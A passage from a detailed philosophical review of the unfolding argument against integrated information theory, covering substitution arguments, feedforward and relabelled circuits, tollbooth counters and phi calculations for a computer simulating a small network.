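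Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, choose the first answer. They reply that if the workspace is defined by its function, the lookup table has one too, and that no theorem shows that the same behaviour is possible both with and without a workspace. Albantakis asks which behaviours would show that a lookup table contains a workspace, and observes that nobody has a method for deciding this. The theorem seems to be missing because "broadcasting" lacks a precise definition. Once the term is precise enough for some machine to lack broadcasting, a lookup table with four rows is enough for a counterexample.

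So the escape works only for theories on which input-output behaviour fully determines consciousness. Most functionalists require more. They usually identify a mental state partly by its relations to other mental states, and a lookup table need not have those relations. Kleiner (2020), in *Brain states matter. A reply to the unfolding argument*, proves that the premises of the unfolding argument create the same problem for almost all theories of consciousness.

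### Predictions, inferences and substitutions

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, describe the source of the problem in abstract terms. An experiment on a physical system produces a dataset, o. One part, oᵢ, concerns the system's internal workings and might come from a brain scan. Another part, oᵣ, contains the subject's report, or behaviour that stands in for a report. The function pred maps o to the set of experiences the theory allows given oᵢ, and the function inf maps o to the experience the experimenter infers from oᵣ. The data falsify the theory if inf(o) is not in pred(o).

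The next step is to substitute a second system that gives the same report but for which the theory predicts something incompatible. Because the report is the same, the experimenter infers the same experience. That experience can't belong to both sets of predicted experiences, so the inference and the prediction conflict for at least one of the two systems. For example, if a recurrent network and its feedforward copy both report a red light, the experimenter infers an experience of red in both cases, but IIT allows that experience only in the recurrent network.

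Such substitutions exist for every possible report if the internal data can vary while the report stays fixed and the theory makes at least two incompatible predictions. Kleiner and Hoel list many candidates besides unfolded networks, including Turing machines, cellular automata and AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. They conclude that either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. The result covers any theory that bases its predictions on internal data independent of reports. They think most current theories do this.

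A theory could avoid substitutions by making its predictions depend entirely on the report, so that oᵢ = f(oᵣ) for some function f. Behaviourism does this, and Kleiner and Hoel think some readings of global workspace theory do too. But the experiment then becomes pointless, because one could evaluate the theory without running it. An experiment can ordinarily turn up internal data and a report that do not fit together. Under strict dependence no such mismatch is possible, since each report fixes the internal data that go with it.

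Other sciences do not seem to face this choice, and Kleiner and Hoel use temperature to explain why. A physicist can calculate a gas's temperature from the motion of its molecules and compare the result with a thermometer reading. The two measurements give independent access to molecular motion and temperature. In consciousness research, Kleiner and Hoel say, the physical system determines both the scan and the report, and experience adds nothing of its own to the data. The contrast is less clear than it looks, because the gas's molecules also determine the thermometer's reading. A thermometer is a good test because its reading depends on temperature, whatever temperature consists of. IIT's supporters would say that a healthy person's report depends on experience in the same way.

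The last step of the proof also has a gap. The report may be accurate in the original system, where the theory predicts an experience, and misleading in the substitute, where it predicts none. The theory would then be correct about both systems. It follows only that every report misleads in some possible system. To conclude that every inference from reports is wrong, one must also assume that a report deserves the same trust whichever system produces it.

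Kleiner and Hoel reject the proposal to trust only human reports because it would mean, for example, that an animal's pain behaviour could never count against a theory that denies it pain. This is a good reason not to ignore other species, but one can give an octopus's behaviour some weight without giving a lookup table's answers the same weight. They also suggest that substitutions may be possible within human brains, for example through magnetic stimulation. If researchers found that stimulation changed what IIT predicts about someone's experience while every report stayed the same, this would be evidence against IIT. But the result of such an experiment is uncertain, so the mere possibility of running it does not refute IIT.

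*No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020) offers a proof that no substitutions exist for a broad class of "Level-1" functionalist theories. This protects them from the first half of the dilemma. But if they avoid it because behaviour alone determines their predictions, the second half applies, and no experiment can test them.

Hoel later applied the argument to large language models. Every computable function has a shortest program, which can replace any other program that computes the function. A theory that judges the two programs differently produces a mismatch, and a theory that always judges them alike depends only on the function. Hoel argues that current language models, which do not keep learning once deployed, are so close to lookup tables and other static substitutes that no testable and non-trivial theory could count them as conscious. He concludes that they are not conscious,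 which follows only if a testable theory must be able to capture the truth about consciousness. He states this assumption openly. He exempts humans because they learn continually, but for a run of fixed length, a feedforward copy can include the changes that learning makes.

### Denying that the copy is equivalent

The psychologist Marius Usher (2021) disputes the premise that feedforward copies exist. He describes a recurrent and a feedforward network that seem equivalent but respond differently to perturbation. As with the damage and stimulation discussed earlier, the example counts only against a copy designed for ordinary inputs.

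A related objection is that recurrent networks can remain active without any input, as a brain does in a dream, while a feedforward network computes its output from its input. This is a problem for the theorems about approximating functions, but not for the layer-by-layer copy, which includes the starting state. If the recurrent pair A and B starts at (1, 0) and its input stays at 0, it alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The copy passes through the same sequence for as many steps as it has layers.

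In their rejoinder, Herzog and colleagues also give a version of the argument that needs no unfolding. A computer that simulates a person's brain could control a robot, and the robot would pass every behavioural test the person passes. Refuting the second premise would therefore not end the dispute.

### The appeal to one's own experience

Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, defend a science of causal structure that goes "beyond functionalism/behaviorism". SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post by a functionalist, describes a draft of their reply. In the draft, they start from the link between experience and report, which each of us knows at first hand. They then reword the third premise to allow that two systems with the same input-output function may still differ in conscious experience, and that one can distinguish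 them by studying how reports relate to the internal mechanisms. SelfAwarePatterns objects that this method still relies on reports, so it cannot distinguish the systems if the reports stay the same whatever the structure. The rewording also adds little, since the original premise already made an exception for internal measurements.

The philosopher Niccolò Negro (2020) challenges the emphasis on reports more directly. He contrasts third-person approaches with those that start from phenomenology, the character of experience as the subject has it. IIT takes the second approach, so it does not start from reports.

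In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) defend this order more fully. They argue that reports are useful evidence only because people have experiences to report. In their example, dozens of dashed ovals flash at once on a dark screen. A viewer can say that there were many, but not where each one was or which ones overlapped. An investigator who relies only on the viewer's answers might conclude that the viewer saw a handful of ovals on a large background. Ellia and colleagues think that this would explain the viewer's ability to report but leave out how the screen looked. The example is a good reason not to equate experience with what people can say about it, but it concerns a person and gives no way to tell whether a feedforward copy would experience the ovals at all.

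Albantakis addresses the dispute about the copy more directly. She argues that in healthy adults first-person experience can validate reports, and that the substituted system lacks this validation. I know that when I say "I see a cat", I usually do have the experience. Other people resemble me in both behaviour and brain structure, so I have good reason to treat their reports the same way. The feedforward copy resembles me only in behaviour, so its reports are weaker evidence, even though they use the same words. She thereby rejects the assumption that Kleiner and Hoel's proof needs.

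It justifies doubt about whether the copy is conscious, but not the confident denial that IIT requires. I know from experience that I am conscious, but not whether that is because of my loops, my living cells or the functions my brain performs. A recurrent silicon machine has loops like mine but no living cells, while a feedforward copy performs some of my brain's functions without the loops. I need a theory to determine which of these similarities matters.

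I couldn't settle the question by becoming the test subject either. Suppose a surgeon gave me the feedforward hearing implant and it ended my experience of sound. I would still say that I could hear, and if the rest of my brain forms my judgements and memories, I would judge and remember that I could. I couldn't notice the loss in any way that affected what I later thought or said.

### Evidence from inside the brain

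Kleiner argues that the unfolding argument fails without the premise that brain activity cannot be used as evidence, and that this premise is unwarranted. Researchers can test internal features without assuming that loops produce consciousness. The premise sounds plausible because it would be circular to make that assumption and then cite loops as proof.

For example, researchers could use magnetic pulses to disrupt signals returning to a visual area, while leaving the first sweep from the eyes intact, and ask volunteers whether a picture disappeared. They would have to trust the volunteers' answers, but they could interpret them without assuming IIT or recurrent processing theory. If many experiments using different methods gave the same result, returning signals would become a tested sign of conscious vision in humans. Researchers could then cautiously use that sign where reports were unavailable.

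Clinicians already do something similar. Ellia and colleagues describe patients who don't respond outwardly but whose brains show the appropriate activity when someone asks them to imagine different scenes. Researchers take this as evidence that the patients are conscious, because healthy people show the same activity. Doerig and colleagues also accept measurements that reliably accompany reports, so the disagreement is narrower than their premise suggests. It is about how far researchers can apply such a sign beyond the people they tested it on.

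Extending the evidence from human brains to an unresponsive patient is a modest step, but extending it to the feedforward copy is not. When magnetic pulses disrupt returning signals in a human brain, they disrupt both the loops and whatever function the loops perform. If the person stops seeing the picture, either loss could be the reason. Separating the two would require removing the loops while preserving the function. The feedforward copy does this, but it is built to give the same reports as the original, so its reports add no evidence. The charge of circularity therefore fails against the use of brain evidence in humans, but it still applies to anyone who cites the copy's low phi as independent evidence that the copy is unconscious.

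### Choosing the theory that explains best

If no measurement can settle the matter, one might judge the copy by whichever theory best explains the human evidence. Albantakis says that a good explanation should account precisely for many facts in a unified way, be coherent, fit with other knowledge, be simpler than its rivals and make testable predictions. IIT's supporters cite several successes. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but does not seem to contribute to experience, and they attribute this to its modular and mostly feedforward anatomy. They attribute the loss of consciousness in deep sleep to a breakdown in how cortical neurons affect each other.

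On this view, IIT's claim about the copy is an untestable consequence of a theory that can be tested elsewhere. Physicists accept such consequences, such as general relativity's description of the inside of black holes, from which no signal can reach us. SelfAwarePatterns, though unsympathetic to IIT, considers this the strongest part of the reply by Tsuchiya and colleagues.

But a functionalist can explain the same facts about humans differently. Perhaps consciousness depends on some function of the cortex that the cerebellum does not perform and that deep sleep interrupts, and human brains use loops because loops require fewer resources. This explanation has the same implications as IIT for the cerebellum and deep sleep, but not for the feedforward copy. Choosing between them depends on which explains more with fewer assumptions. IIT has the advantage of defining phi exactly, while workspace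 theorists have not said exactly which systems contain a workspace, but this precision does not show that IIT is true.

IIT also makes predictions that functionalists would not expect. According to Albantakis, neurons that are silent but able to fire may contribute to experience, and changing connections within the main complex should change experience even if activity stays the same. Researchers are evaluating the first prediction. Both are awkward to test because people report their experience by speaking or pressing a button, which requires neural activity. If experience changed but activity stayed the same everywhere, the report would be the same. A test therefore has to keep activity the same in one region at one time and look for a difference in what the person later reports.

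Kleiner and Hoel point out that more than one set of physical requirements could fit the same properties of experience, so proponents cannot avoid this reliance on tests by deriving their theory from those properties alone.

### The rejoinder of 2022

Herzog and colleagues think the whole debate comes down to whether first-person experience can support a theory independently of third-person data. They say it cannot, because science needs measurements and scientists can measure experience only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them. They also reject the idea that experience is a ground truth that comes before the data, because scientists are supposed to support their theories with data.

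This argument is persuasive against anyone who thinks introspection alone could establish IIT, but less so against Albantakis, who uses experience to explain why human reports deserve trust and then tests the theory on human data. Herzog and colleagues deny that such tests can count as evidence for or against IIT as a theory of consciousness.

According to IIT, the feedforward copy can report a cat while experiencing nothing, and the altered network can report a cat while smelling ham. Herzog and colleagues infer that on IIT consciousness has no effect on anything measurable, including what people say about it. They call this "dissociative epiphenomenalism" (an epiphenomenon has causes but no effects). If so, we could not trust reports of experience. But IIT's axioms are based on such reports, so anyone who accepts the theory would have to distrust the basis for its axioms.

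This goes too far as a claim about causes. A smoke alarm also sounds when someone presses its test button, but smoke still sets it off in a fire. Similarly, some systems could say "I see a cat" without having the experience, while in humans the experience helps cause the words. IIT identifies a conscious complex with physical units that have causal power, and in a human brain those units can affect the muscles used in speech.

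The part about trust is harder to answer. If experiences and reports can differ as easily as they do in the ham network, IIT needs to explain why they match in people. Its supporters have part of an explanation. Albantakis describes evolution experiments on simulated agents, in which integrated information rises over generations when the environment is complex enough and the agents face biological constraints. Selection for efficiency would also remove a ham device that serves no useful function. This explains why brains have high phi, but not why the structure inside a brain should be the experience that its owner describes. Functionalists can explain the match more easily, because they hold that causing the right reports is part of what makes a state the experience it is.

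The unfolding argument still shows that evidence from humans has a limit. Such evidence may show that loops matter in our brains, but without a further principle it can't show whether a copy that behaves the same way without loops is conscious. Integrated information theorists who call the copy unconscious and functionalists who call it conscious are both extending a theory beyond the cases in which anyone can check it.

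### The exchange in 2025

A large experiment comparing IIT with global neuronal workspace theory, the version of workspace theory about the human brain, led to accusations that IIT was pseudoscience. In 2025, *Nature Neuroscience* published an exchange on the question, in which Klincewicz and colleagues made the case against IIT and Tononi and colleagues replied.

Albantakis discusses the exchange in terms of two forms of the theory. "Weak" IIT looks for things that accompany integrated information in the brain. "Strong" IIT holds that every experience, in any system, is identical to the structure of causes and effects that a complex specifies. The testability challenge concerns the strong form, which is also the one that yields the verdict on feedforward copies. Critics also worry that the theory leads to panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present in all things. Albantakis answers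 that IIT sets strict conditions that many things don't meet. She cites the reply by Tononi and colleagues for this answer and for the view that only our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it, can validate a theory of consciousness. This view bears on the first premise of the unfolding argument.

Strong IIT is easier to refute than to confirm. Its identity claim covers every system, so one clear failure in people would refute it. If silencing inactive neurons made no difference to experience under conditions where IIT predicts a difference, that would count against both strong and weak IIT. Defenders of strong IIT could not dismiss the volunteers' reports as unreliable, because they have said that healthy adults are the people whose reports we can trust. If silencing the neurons did change experience as predicted, IIT would gain support as an account of human brains, but whether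 a feedforward copy is conscious would still depend on how far one was willing to extend the theory.

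## Circuits that pass through the same internal states

Feedforward copies are usually much larger than the networks they imitate and work differently inside. A defender of IIT can therefore call the comparison unfair, because the two differ in much more than phi. Hanson and Walker designed their 2019 examples to rule out this reply. The two networks in each example have the same number of units, and their internal states correspond one to one. According to the version of IIT that Hanson and Walker used, one network has positive phi and the other has none.

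### Two gates and a change of labels

In the smaller example, A is an AND unit and B is an OR unit, and each reads both A and B. In the partner network, A copies its own previous state, and B is again an OR unit that reads both.

| Present state (A, B) | Next state in AND/OR | Next state in COPY/OR |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

The two columns differ in one row, but in both networks three states never change and the fourth leads into one of those three. Swapping the labels 01 and 11 throughout the AND/OR column and its present states gives the four rules of COPY/OR. The rule 00 → 00 stays the same, 01 → 01 becomes 11 → 11, 10 → 01 becomes 10 → 11, and 11 → 11 becomes 01 → 01.

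The swap works because the AND/OR network never changes whether its two units differ. If A and B have the same state, "A AND B" and "A OR B" also have the same state, and if A and B differ, so do the two results. In COPY/OR, unit A directly stores whether the two AND/OR units differ, so it only needs to copy itself. Unit B stores the same thing as in AND/OR. A therefore needs no input from B, which removes the loop between the units.

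Hanson and Walker (2019) say only that the AND/OR pair has positive phi. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, give the value as 0.0903, using the 2014 formula and the standard software. Hanson (2021), in *Falsification of the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, specifies that the pair is in state 00. This value is not unique, because the 2014 formula sometimes finds several equally good candidates for the cause or effect of a unit and has no rule for choosing among them. For the AND/OR pair, the different choices lead to 83 different values, one of which is zero.

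Under the 2023 version of the theory, both networks have a system phi of zero in every state, so the contrast between them disappears. When the AND/OR pair is in state 00, cutting the connection from B to A changes no probability, because an AND unit that reads its own 0 will be 0 next whatever its other input is. The loss is therefore zero. The same is true in state 01. In state 11, cutting the connection from A to B changes no probability, because an OR unit that reads its own 1 will stay at 1. The pair can never reach state 10 from any other state, so that state has no cause within the pair and also scores zero. The two mutual copiers still differ from their relabelled partner under the 2023 version, since they score 2 ibits and the partner scores zero.

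### Splitting the states in half

Hanson and Walker found the new labels with a method from the theory of automata, which are abstract machines that move between a finite number of states. The method looks for a "preserved partition", a way of sorting the states into blocks so that all the states in one block move to the same block at the next step. (This sorts states, whereas the partitions used to calculate phi cut connections between units.)

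The states of the AND/OR pair can be divided into two blocks, one containing 00 and 11 and the other containing 01 and 10. Each block leads only to itself, so the partition is preserved, and one binary unit can track the current block without any other information. The next partition splits each block in half, which here leaves single states. This partition is always preserved because each state has only one successor. A second unit records which half of the block the network is in. It may need input from the first unit, but the first never needs input from it.

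For a network of n binary units, which has 2ⁿ states, the method needs a sequence of n such partitions, each splitting every block of the previous partition into equal halves. Each partition becomes one unit of the new network. If the sequence exists, the new network has one-way wiring and no extra units.

Hanson and Walker also apply the method to a network of two XNOR gates (ON when their inputs agree) and one XOR gate. The 2014 formula gives this network positive phi in every state it can reach. In the partner network, one unit flips at every step, another never changes, and the third copies the second. The flipping unit isn't connected to the others, so a network that IIT 3.0 treats as one whole has the same sequence of states as a device in two disconnected pieces.

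The method often fails, as a two-unit network shows. At each step, A becomes the XOR of A and B, and B copies A's previous state. State 00 stays the same, while the other three states form a cycle, 01 → 10 → 11 → 01. Each of the three ways to divide the four states into two pairs puts 00 with one state from the cycle and leaves the other two together. One of those two moves to the other, and the other moves to the state paired with 00, so they always move to different pairs. No relabelling can therefore remove the loop from this network. Under the 2023 version, the network scores 2 ibits in every state, by the same calculation as for the mutual copiers.

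Hanson and Walker concede that some computations with eight states can't run on three binary units without feedback. They say feedback has "functional consequences" in those cases. Phi is therefore not completely independent of function once the number of units is fixed.

### What the Krohn-Rhodes theorem guarantees

When no one-to-one version exists, Hanson and Walker use a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965. By this theorem, a one-way chain of simple components, called a cascade, can imitate any finite automaton. Several states of the cascade may stand for one state of the original, so the cascade can be much larger. Hanson and Walker conclude that every system with positive phi has a feedforward version with zero phi.

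That conclusion depends on what the components are made of. The theorem uses one kind of component that stores a value until an input overwrites it, which a single binary unit can do, and another in which every input rearranges the component's states without merging any of them. A counter that cycles through three states is of the second kind, and the theorem cannot break it down further. Building this counter from binary units takes at least two, because one unit has only two states.

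Those units must also form a loop. If each unit in a network of error-free binary units with constant input reads only itself and earlier units, the network can have cycles of 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps, but never 3, however many units it has. The first unit reads only itself, so it either settles down or alternates, and its states repeat every one or two steps. The next unit receives the same series of influences during each full round of the first, so each round has the same overall effect on it, which is to keep its state, flip it, or leave it in a fixed state. Its states therefore repeat after one or two rounds. In the same way, each further unit leaves the length of the cycle unchanged or doubles it.

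So the three-state circle above has no zero-phi version made of binary units that runs forever. A cascade would send signals one way between its components, but the two units inside the three-state component would still form a loop, and IIT could count them as a complex. A copy with a separate layer for each step avoids the loop, but it runs for only a fixed number of steps. If three-state units are allowed, one of them could go round the circle alone. But if units may have any number of states, a single unit can replace any machine, so the existence of a version without loops between units shows very little.

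### Two circuits for a tollbooth

A machine that counts to eight avoids this problem because eight is a power of two. In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) describe a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters, and they design two electronic circuits for it. Each circuit has three flip-flops, memory devices that each hold one bit and can keep, set, clear or reverse it when a clock signal arrives.

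| Coins since the barrier last rose | Circuit with feedback | One-way circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

The eighth coin returns either circuit to 000, and the barrier's motor responds to that state. The one-way circuit counts in binary, with the least significant digit on the left. Its first flip-flop reverses with every coin. The second reverses when the first is ON, and the third reverses when the first two are both ON. No flip-flop sends a signal to an earlier one.

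Hanson and Walker assigned the other circuit's labels at random, except for 000. Its flip-flops depend on each other in both directions. Under the 2014 formula, its phi is positive in all eight states, while the one-way circuit's is always zero. In state 101, the feedback circuit's phi is 1.7187, according to the later paper. Ties produce 344 alternative values, more than for the AND/OR pair, but none is zero, so the ambiguity doesn't change how the theory classes this circuit.

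A randomly chosen labeling was very likely to produce feedback. With 000 fixed, there are 5,040 ways to assign the other seven labels to the other seven states. Only 96 of them give strictly one-way wiring, because the first split must separate odd counts from even ones and the next must separate the counts by their remainder after division by four. The one-way circuit is still a very natural way for an engineer to encode the count.

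### Refuted at one level and untestable at another

Hanson and Walker explain how the circuits differ by describing each machine at three levels. They take the names of the upper two levels from Chalmers.

A finite-state automaton (FSA) description specifies the inputs, the outputs and the order of the states, but the states are only names, such as "three coins so far". Both tollbooths have the same FSA description. They differ in their combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) descriptions, which also specify each state as a combination of the states of the parts, such as 101 or 110. The lowest level of description specifies the gates. An engineer can build the same CSA from AND, OR and NOT gates or entirely from NAND gates (OFF only when all their inputs are ON). Hanson and Walker say that this choice makes no difference to phi, which is true if the flip-flops are the units and the gates between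 them count only as wiring.

Hanson and Walker then apply Kleiner and Hoel's result about predictions and inferences. If researchers judge whether a machine is conscious from its FSA description, they must reach the same judgement about both tollbooths. IIT makes different predictions about the two, so it is wrong about at least one. If researchers judge from the CSA description instead, the only difference they can use is the labelling, and phi is calculated from that same labelling. The prediction and the evidence for it then have the same source, so no result could count against the prediction. Hanson and Walker conclude that IIT is already refuted at the FSA level and unfalsifiable at the CSA level.

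This is a concrete case of the dilemma that Doerig and colleagues drew from the feedforward copy, and it relies on the same questionable assumption, that behaviour is equally good evidence of consciousness in every system. In the journal version of the tollbooth paper, *Formalizing falsification for theories of consciousness across computational hierarchies* (2021), Hanson and Walker largely accept that this assumption can be questioned. They write that no method of inferring consciousness is neutral between theories, and that a scientist can always reject the inference instead of the prediction. They also allow that an unfalsifiable theory may still be scientific if it connects with other ideas in a way that exposes its principles to observation. The tollbooths therefore refute IIT only for someone who already accepts that behaviour, or the abstract order of states, settles whether a system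 is conscious.

The circuits do allow a tighter comparison. A defender of IIT can no longer appeal to extra units, extra memory or a different series of internal states. Also, not every functionalist can dismiss one of the machines as a lookup table, since both keep a running count in the same number of parts.

Hanson and Walker propose that any measure of consciousness should give the same value to all machines with the same FSA description. Their example is group complexity, a number based on a machine's Krohn-Rhodes decomposition, though they admit that it seems much too simple to capture experience. Their requirement would rule out more than IIT. Chalmers, a functionalist of a kind, introduced CSA descriptions because he thought FSA descriptions were too coarse to capture the organisation on which a mind depends. He could hold that two machines with the same FSA description have different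 minds, or that only one has a mind, without accepting any claim about phi. So the disagreement over the tollbooths is partly among functionalists, about how much internal organisation matters.

### Three counters in the 2023 paper

Albantakis and colleagues, from Tononi's group, use almost the same example to illustrate the theory. They describe three networks that count eight coins. Each network has three error-free binary units and moves one step round a circle of eight states when a coin arrives, and otherwise stays where it is. All three begin with 000, 100 and 010, then go through the remaining states in different orders. The calculations are for state 100.

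| Network | System phi | Structure phi |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 ibits | 21.01 ibits |
| Second | 2 ibits | 3.64 ibits |
| Third | 0 ibits | None for the whole; low in each smaller complex |

As with the mutual copiers, a loss of 2 ibits means that a cut lowers a state's probability from 1 to ¼.

The first two networks are each a single complex with the same system phi, so both are conscious according to the theory. But their structure phi differs by a factor of almost six. The first has six distinctions (subsets of units with a cause and effect of their own) and many relations among them. The second has fewer of both, and its distinctions are completely different. The theory therefore implies that the two networks differ in how much they experience and what they experience, although both only count the same coins. This goes further than the tollbooth example, where the labels determined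 only whether phi was zero.

The third network is not a complex. In the published paper, Albantakis and colleagues say that it splits into three smaller complexes. In their preprint, they say that it splits into two, and explain that unit A has connections to the other two units but receives none from them.

They sum up the comparison as "being is not doing". The three networks behave the same outwardly and go through their internal states in the same order, but the authors hold that what each network is depends on how its parts affect each other. By the same reasoning, a system that has stopped changing does nothing but could still have a rich experience, if its units would respond in the right ways when disturbed.

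This presentation makes clear what the theory implies but gives no independent reason to accept it. Someone who doubts that structure phi measures experience will find it no easier to believe that one coin counter has almost six times as much experience as another.

### Whether a label is only a name

Hanson and Walker describe the difference between their paired networks as a permutation of labels, which suggests that it is harmless. They also argue that the choice of labels is arbitrary with respect to the outside world. Their examples have only one kind of input, so the environment cannot favour one encoding over another. They contrast this with a register that shifts its bits along by one place at each step and takes in a new bit at one end. In that register, the task determines which bit must be where.

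But the label 110 also stands for a physical state, in which the first two flip-flops are ON and the third is OFF. Writing a different label on the diagram would not change the circuit or its phi. An engineer has to rewire the circuit to make it go through the other series of states.

The circuits behave differently when someone interferes with a single part. In the tollbooth with feedback, when the first two flip-flops are at 1 and 0, the next coin switches the first to 0 if the third is at 0, but leaves it at 1 if the third is at 1. In the one-way circuit, the first flip-flop reverses with every coin, regardless of the third's state.

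Faults can change how the tollbooth behaves. Suppose the first flip-flop sticks at 0. The one-way circuit can never leave 000, because the other two flip-flops can't turn ON until the first does, so the barrier rises for every coin. The circuit with feedback goes from 000 to 010 to 001 and back to 000, so the barrier rises after every third coin.

The match between these paired networks applies to whole states, but not necessarily to individual units. If both networks are set to corresponding states, they will continue to match. But changing one unit in the first network can correspond to changing several in the second. In the AND/OR pair, reversing B also changes whether A and B differ, so one has to reverse both units of COPY/OR to produce the same effect.

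Noise causes a similar problem. If the AND and OR units sometimes make independent errors, an error in B corresponds to simultaneous errors in both units of COPY/OR. The partner network's errors would then have to be correlated, but IIT's calculation assumes that units make errors independently. This matters because every error-free network, including all the circuits in this section, scores zero under the 2026 revision. Adding noise can give the circuits with feedback a positive score again, but then their partners no longer match them exactly. If errors were very rare, a circuit and its partner would still behave almost identically for a long time, so the revision only weakens the argument.

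A label in these examples is a physical fact that anyone with the right tools can check, so phi does not depend on mere names here. This does not explain why the fact should matter to experience when many others, such as the colour of the circuit board, do not. IIT's explanation is that experience is unitary and that only two-way influence among its parts could make a physical system unitary in the same sense. Hanson and Walker reject the second claim, and measuring a tollbooth could not settle the disagreement.

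### Units that feed back to themselves

Every one-way circuit in these examples contains units that take their own last state as input. Without such units or larger loops, an input can affect a network for only as many steps as the network's longest path, so the tollbooth couldn't keep a count while waiting for the next coin. The one-way tollbooth therefore has feedback, but only within single units.

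In the 2014 version of IIT, this feedback didn't count because, as Hanson notes, a system needed at least two units to have positive phi. A circuit with one-way wiring between its units therefore scored zero, and so did every part of it. The 2023 version allows complexes of one unit, which Albantakis and colleagues call "monads". In the one-way tollbooth, each flip-flop either keeps or reverses its state when a coin arrives, depending on the flip-flops before it. If those earlier flip-flops are held fixed, its next state depends entirely on its present one, so it scores 1 ibit on its own. The circuit as a whole still has a system phi of zero, but it contains three complexes of one unit each.

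The AND/OR example gives an even odder result on this version. In state 00, unit B of the AND/OR pair keeps its own state as long as A is 0, so B is a complex with 1 ibit. Because B is 0, unit A will be 0 whatever its own state was, so it has 0 ibits. In the corresponding state of COPY/OR, A always copies itself and B copies itself while A is 0, so both are complexes with 1 ibit. The network that Hanson and Walker presented as unconscious therefore contains two minimal conscious units, one more than the network they presented as conscious.

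This result also depends on the choice of units. Engineers usually build a flip-flop from gates that feed into each other, because this loop holds the bit. If each gate counts as a unit, even the one-way tollbooth contains loops between units. These loops form three small sets, with one-way connections from set to set. Under IIT, the right level of detail is the one at which phi is highest, so that criterion would determine whether a flip-flop counts as one unit or several.

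The 2023 version of the theory implies that at least some ways of wiring a coin counter produce one subject with three parts, and that others produce several separate subjects, each of which experiences almost nothing. The two tollbooths therefore do not divide neatly into a conscious machine and an unconscious one. People who think that a coin counter has no experience at all will reject both descriptions, but anyone who accepts them still has to explain why the same count, held in the same number of flip-flops, should belong to one subject in one machine and to three in another.

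## A computer that simulates a small network

Each tollbooth circuit is wired for a single job. A stored-program computer has fixed wiring too, but the program in its memory determines what it does, so it can imitate many other machines. In principle, it might imitate a brain. Tononi and Koch conclude in *Consciousness* that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing".

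They give two reasons. The first is that a simulation is virtual. In the preprint of *Consciousness*, they point out that a simulated giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer, and they consider the phi of simulated neurons just as virtual. This reason doesn't settle much because, they add, the computer itself is as real as a brain, and its physical parts might have a high phi of their own. Their second reason addresses this possibility. They "suspect" that the computer would break down into many tiny complexes, because each element in a digital circuit connects to only a few others.

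In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, checked this suspicion on a computer small enough to analyse.

### Four units and 117 units

*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes a 117-unit computer that simulates a network of four error-free binary units, P, Q, R and S, connected in loops. Data registers hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S, and the program holds the network's transition table. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one signal from several, uses the current state to look up the next state. Buffers keep the result until a clock lets the data registers change.

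The table has 16 rows of four bits each, so 64 bits are enough to specify any error-free network of four units. The computer needs so many more units than the network partly because it has to store and look up the rules that the network has built into its wiring. The computer takes eight updates to reproduce one step of the network. Its data registers hold the old state during those updates, then switch to the state that P, Q, R and S would have reached. The registers therefore go through the same sequence of states as the network for as long as both run.

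Unlike the feedforward copy, this computer contains loops and never runs out of layers. Loops are necessary for positive system phi, but they don't guarantee it.

By the 2023 formula, the four-unit network is a single complex. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) gives its structure phi as 391.25 ibits. The computer as a whole has a system phi of zero and breaks down into 24 small complexes, each with a structure phi of at most 6. (Chandaria and colleagues give "<6" as the value for the computer, but Marshall and colleagues apply the limit to each small complex.) The 24 values would sum to at most 144, but the theory does not add them, because it treats each complex as a separate subject. The later version of *Only what exists can cause* (2022), an essay on free will, discusses the study. It calls the computer as a whole an aggregate of "dust" and lists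 memory registers and the clock among the parts with positive system phi.

Marshall and colleagues attribute the low values to bottlenecks, where many influences must pass through a few parts. One-way connections also lower the values. A computer's clock normally sends signals to the registers and receives none from them, so any set containing both scores zero, just as a feedforward pair does. The same applies to program memory that the machine reads but never rewrites.

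### Changing the program

Findlay and colleagues also had the computer simulate a different network. Its four units, W, X, Y and Z, follow Rule 110, in which each unit's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The causes and effects within this network are very different from those within the first, but the computer's complexes remain small and simple.

Loading a new program changes the bits in memory but not the connections. Turning an AND unit into an XOR unit in a hard-wired network requires replacing the gate. In this kind of computer, it requires only changing the stored bits from 0, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 1, 1, 0, which the same multiplexer then reads.

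The program could in principle affect phi, because its stored bits are part of the system's state. If those bits are all 0, the multiplexer outputs 0 whatever the data registers contain, but if they are 0, 1, 1, 0, its output depends on both registers it reads. The claim that the program makes no important difference therefore rests on the calculations for particular programs and on the bottlenecks that all programs share. *Only what exists can cause* goes beyond the calculations in claiming that the computer's structures would be the same whatever it simulated. Marshall and colleagues claim only that the structures remain "qualitatively similar".

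The numbers also depend on the 2023 formula. Under the 2026 revision, the original four-unit network would score zero as well, because its units never make errors. Marshall and colleagues propose adding randomness to both the simulated network and the computer in future work. This might well restore the contrast, but the existing figures can't show that it would.

### From 117 units to larger machines

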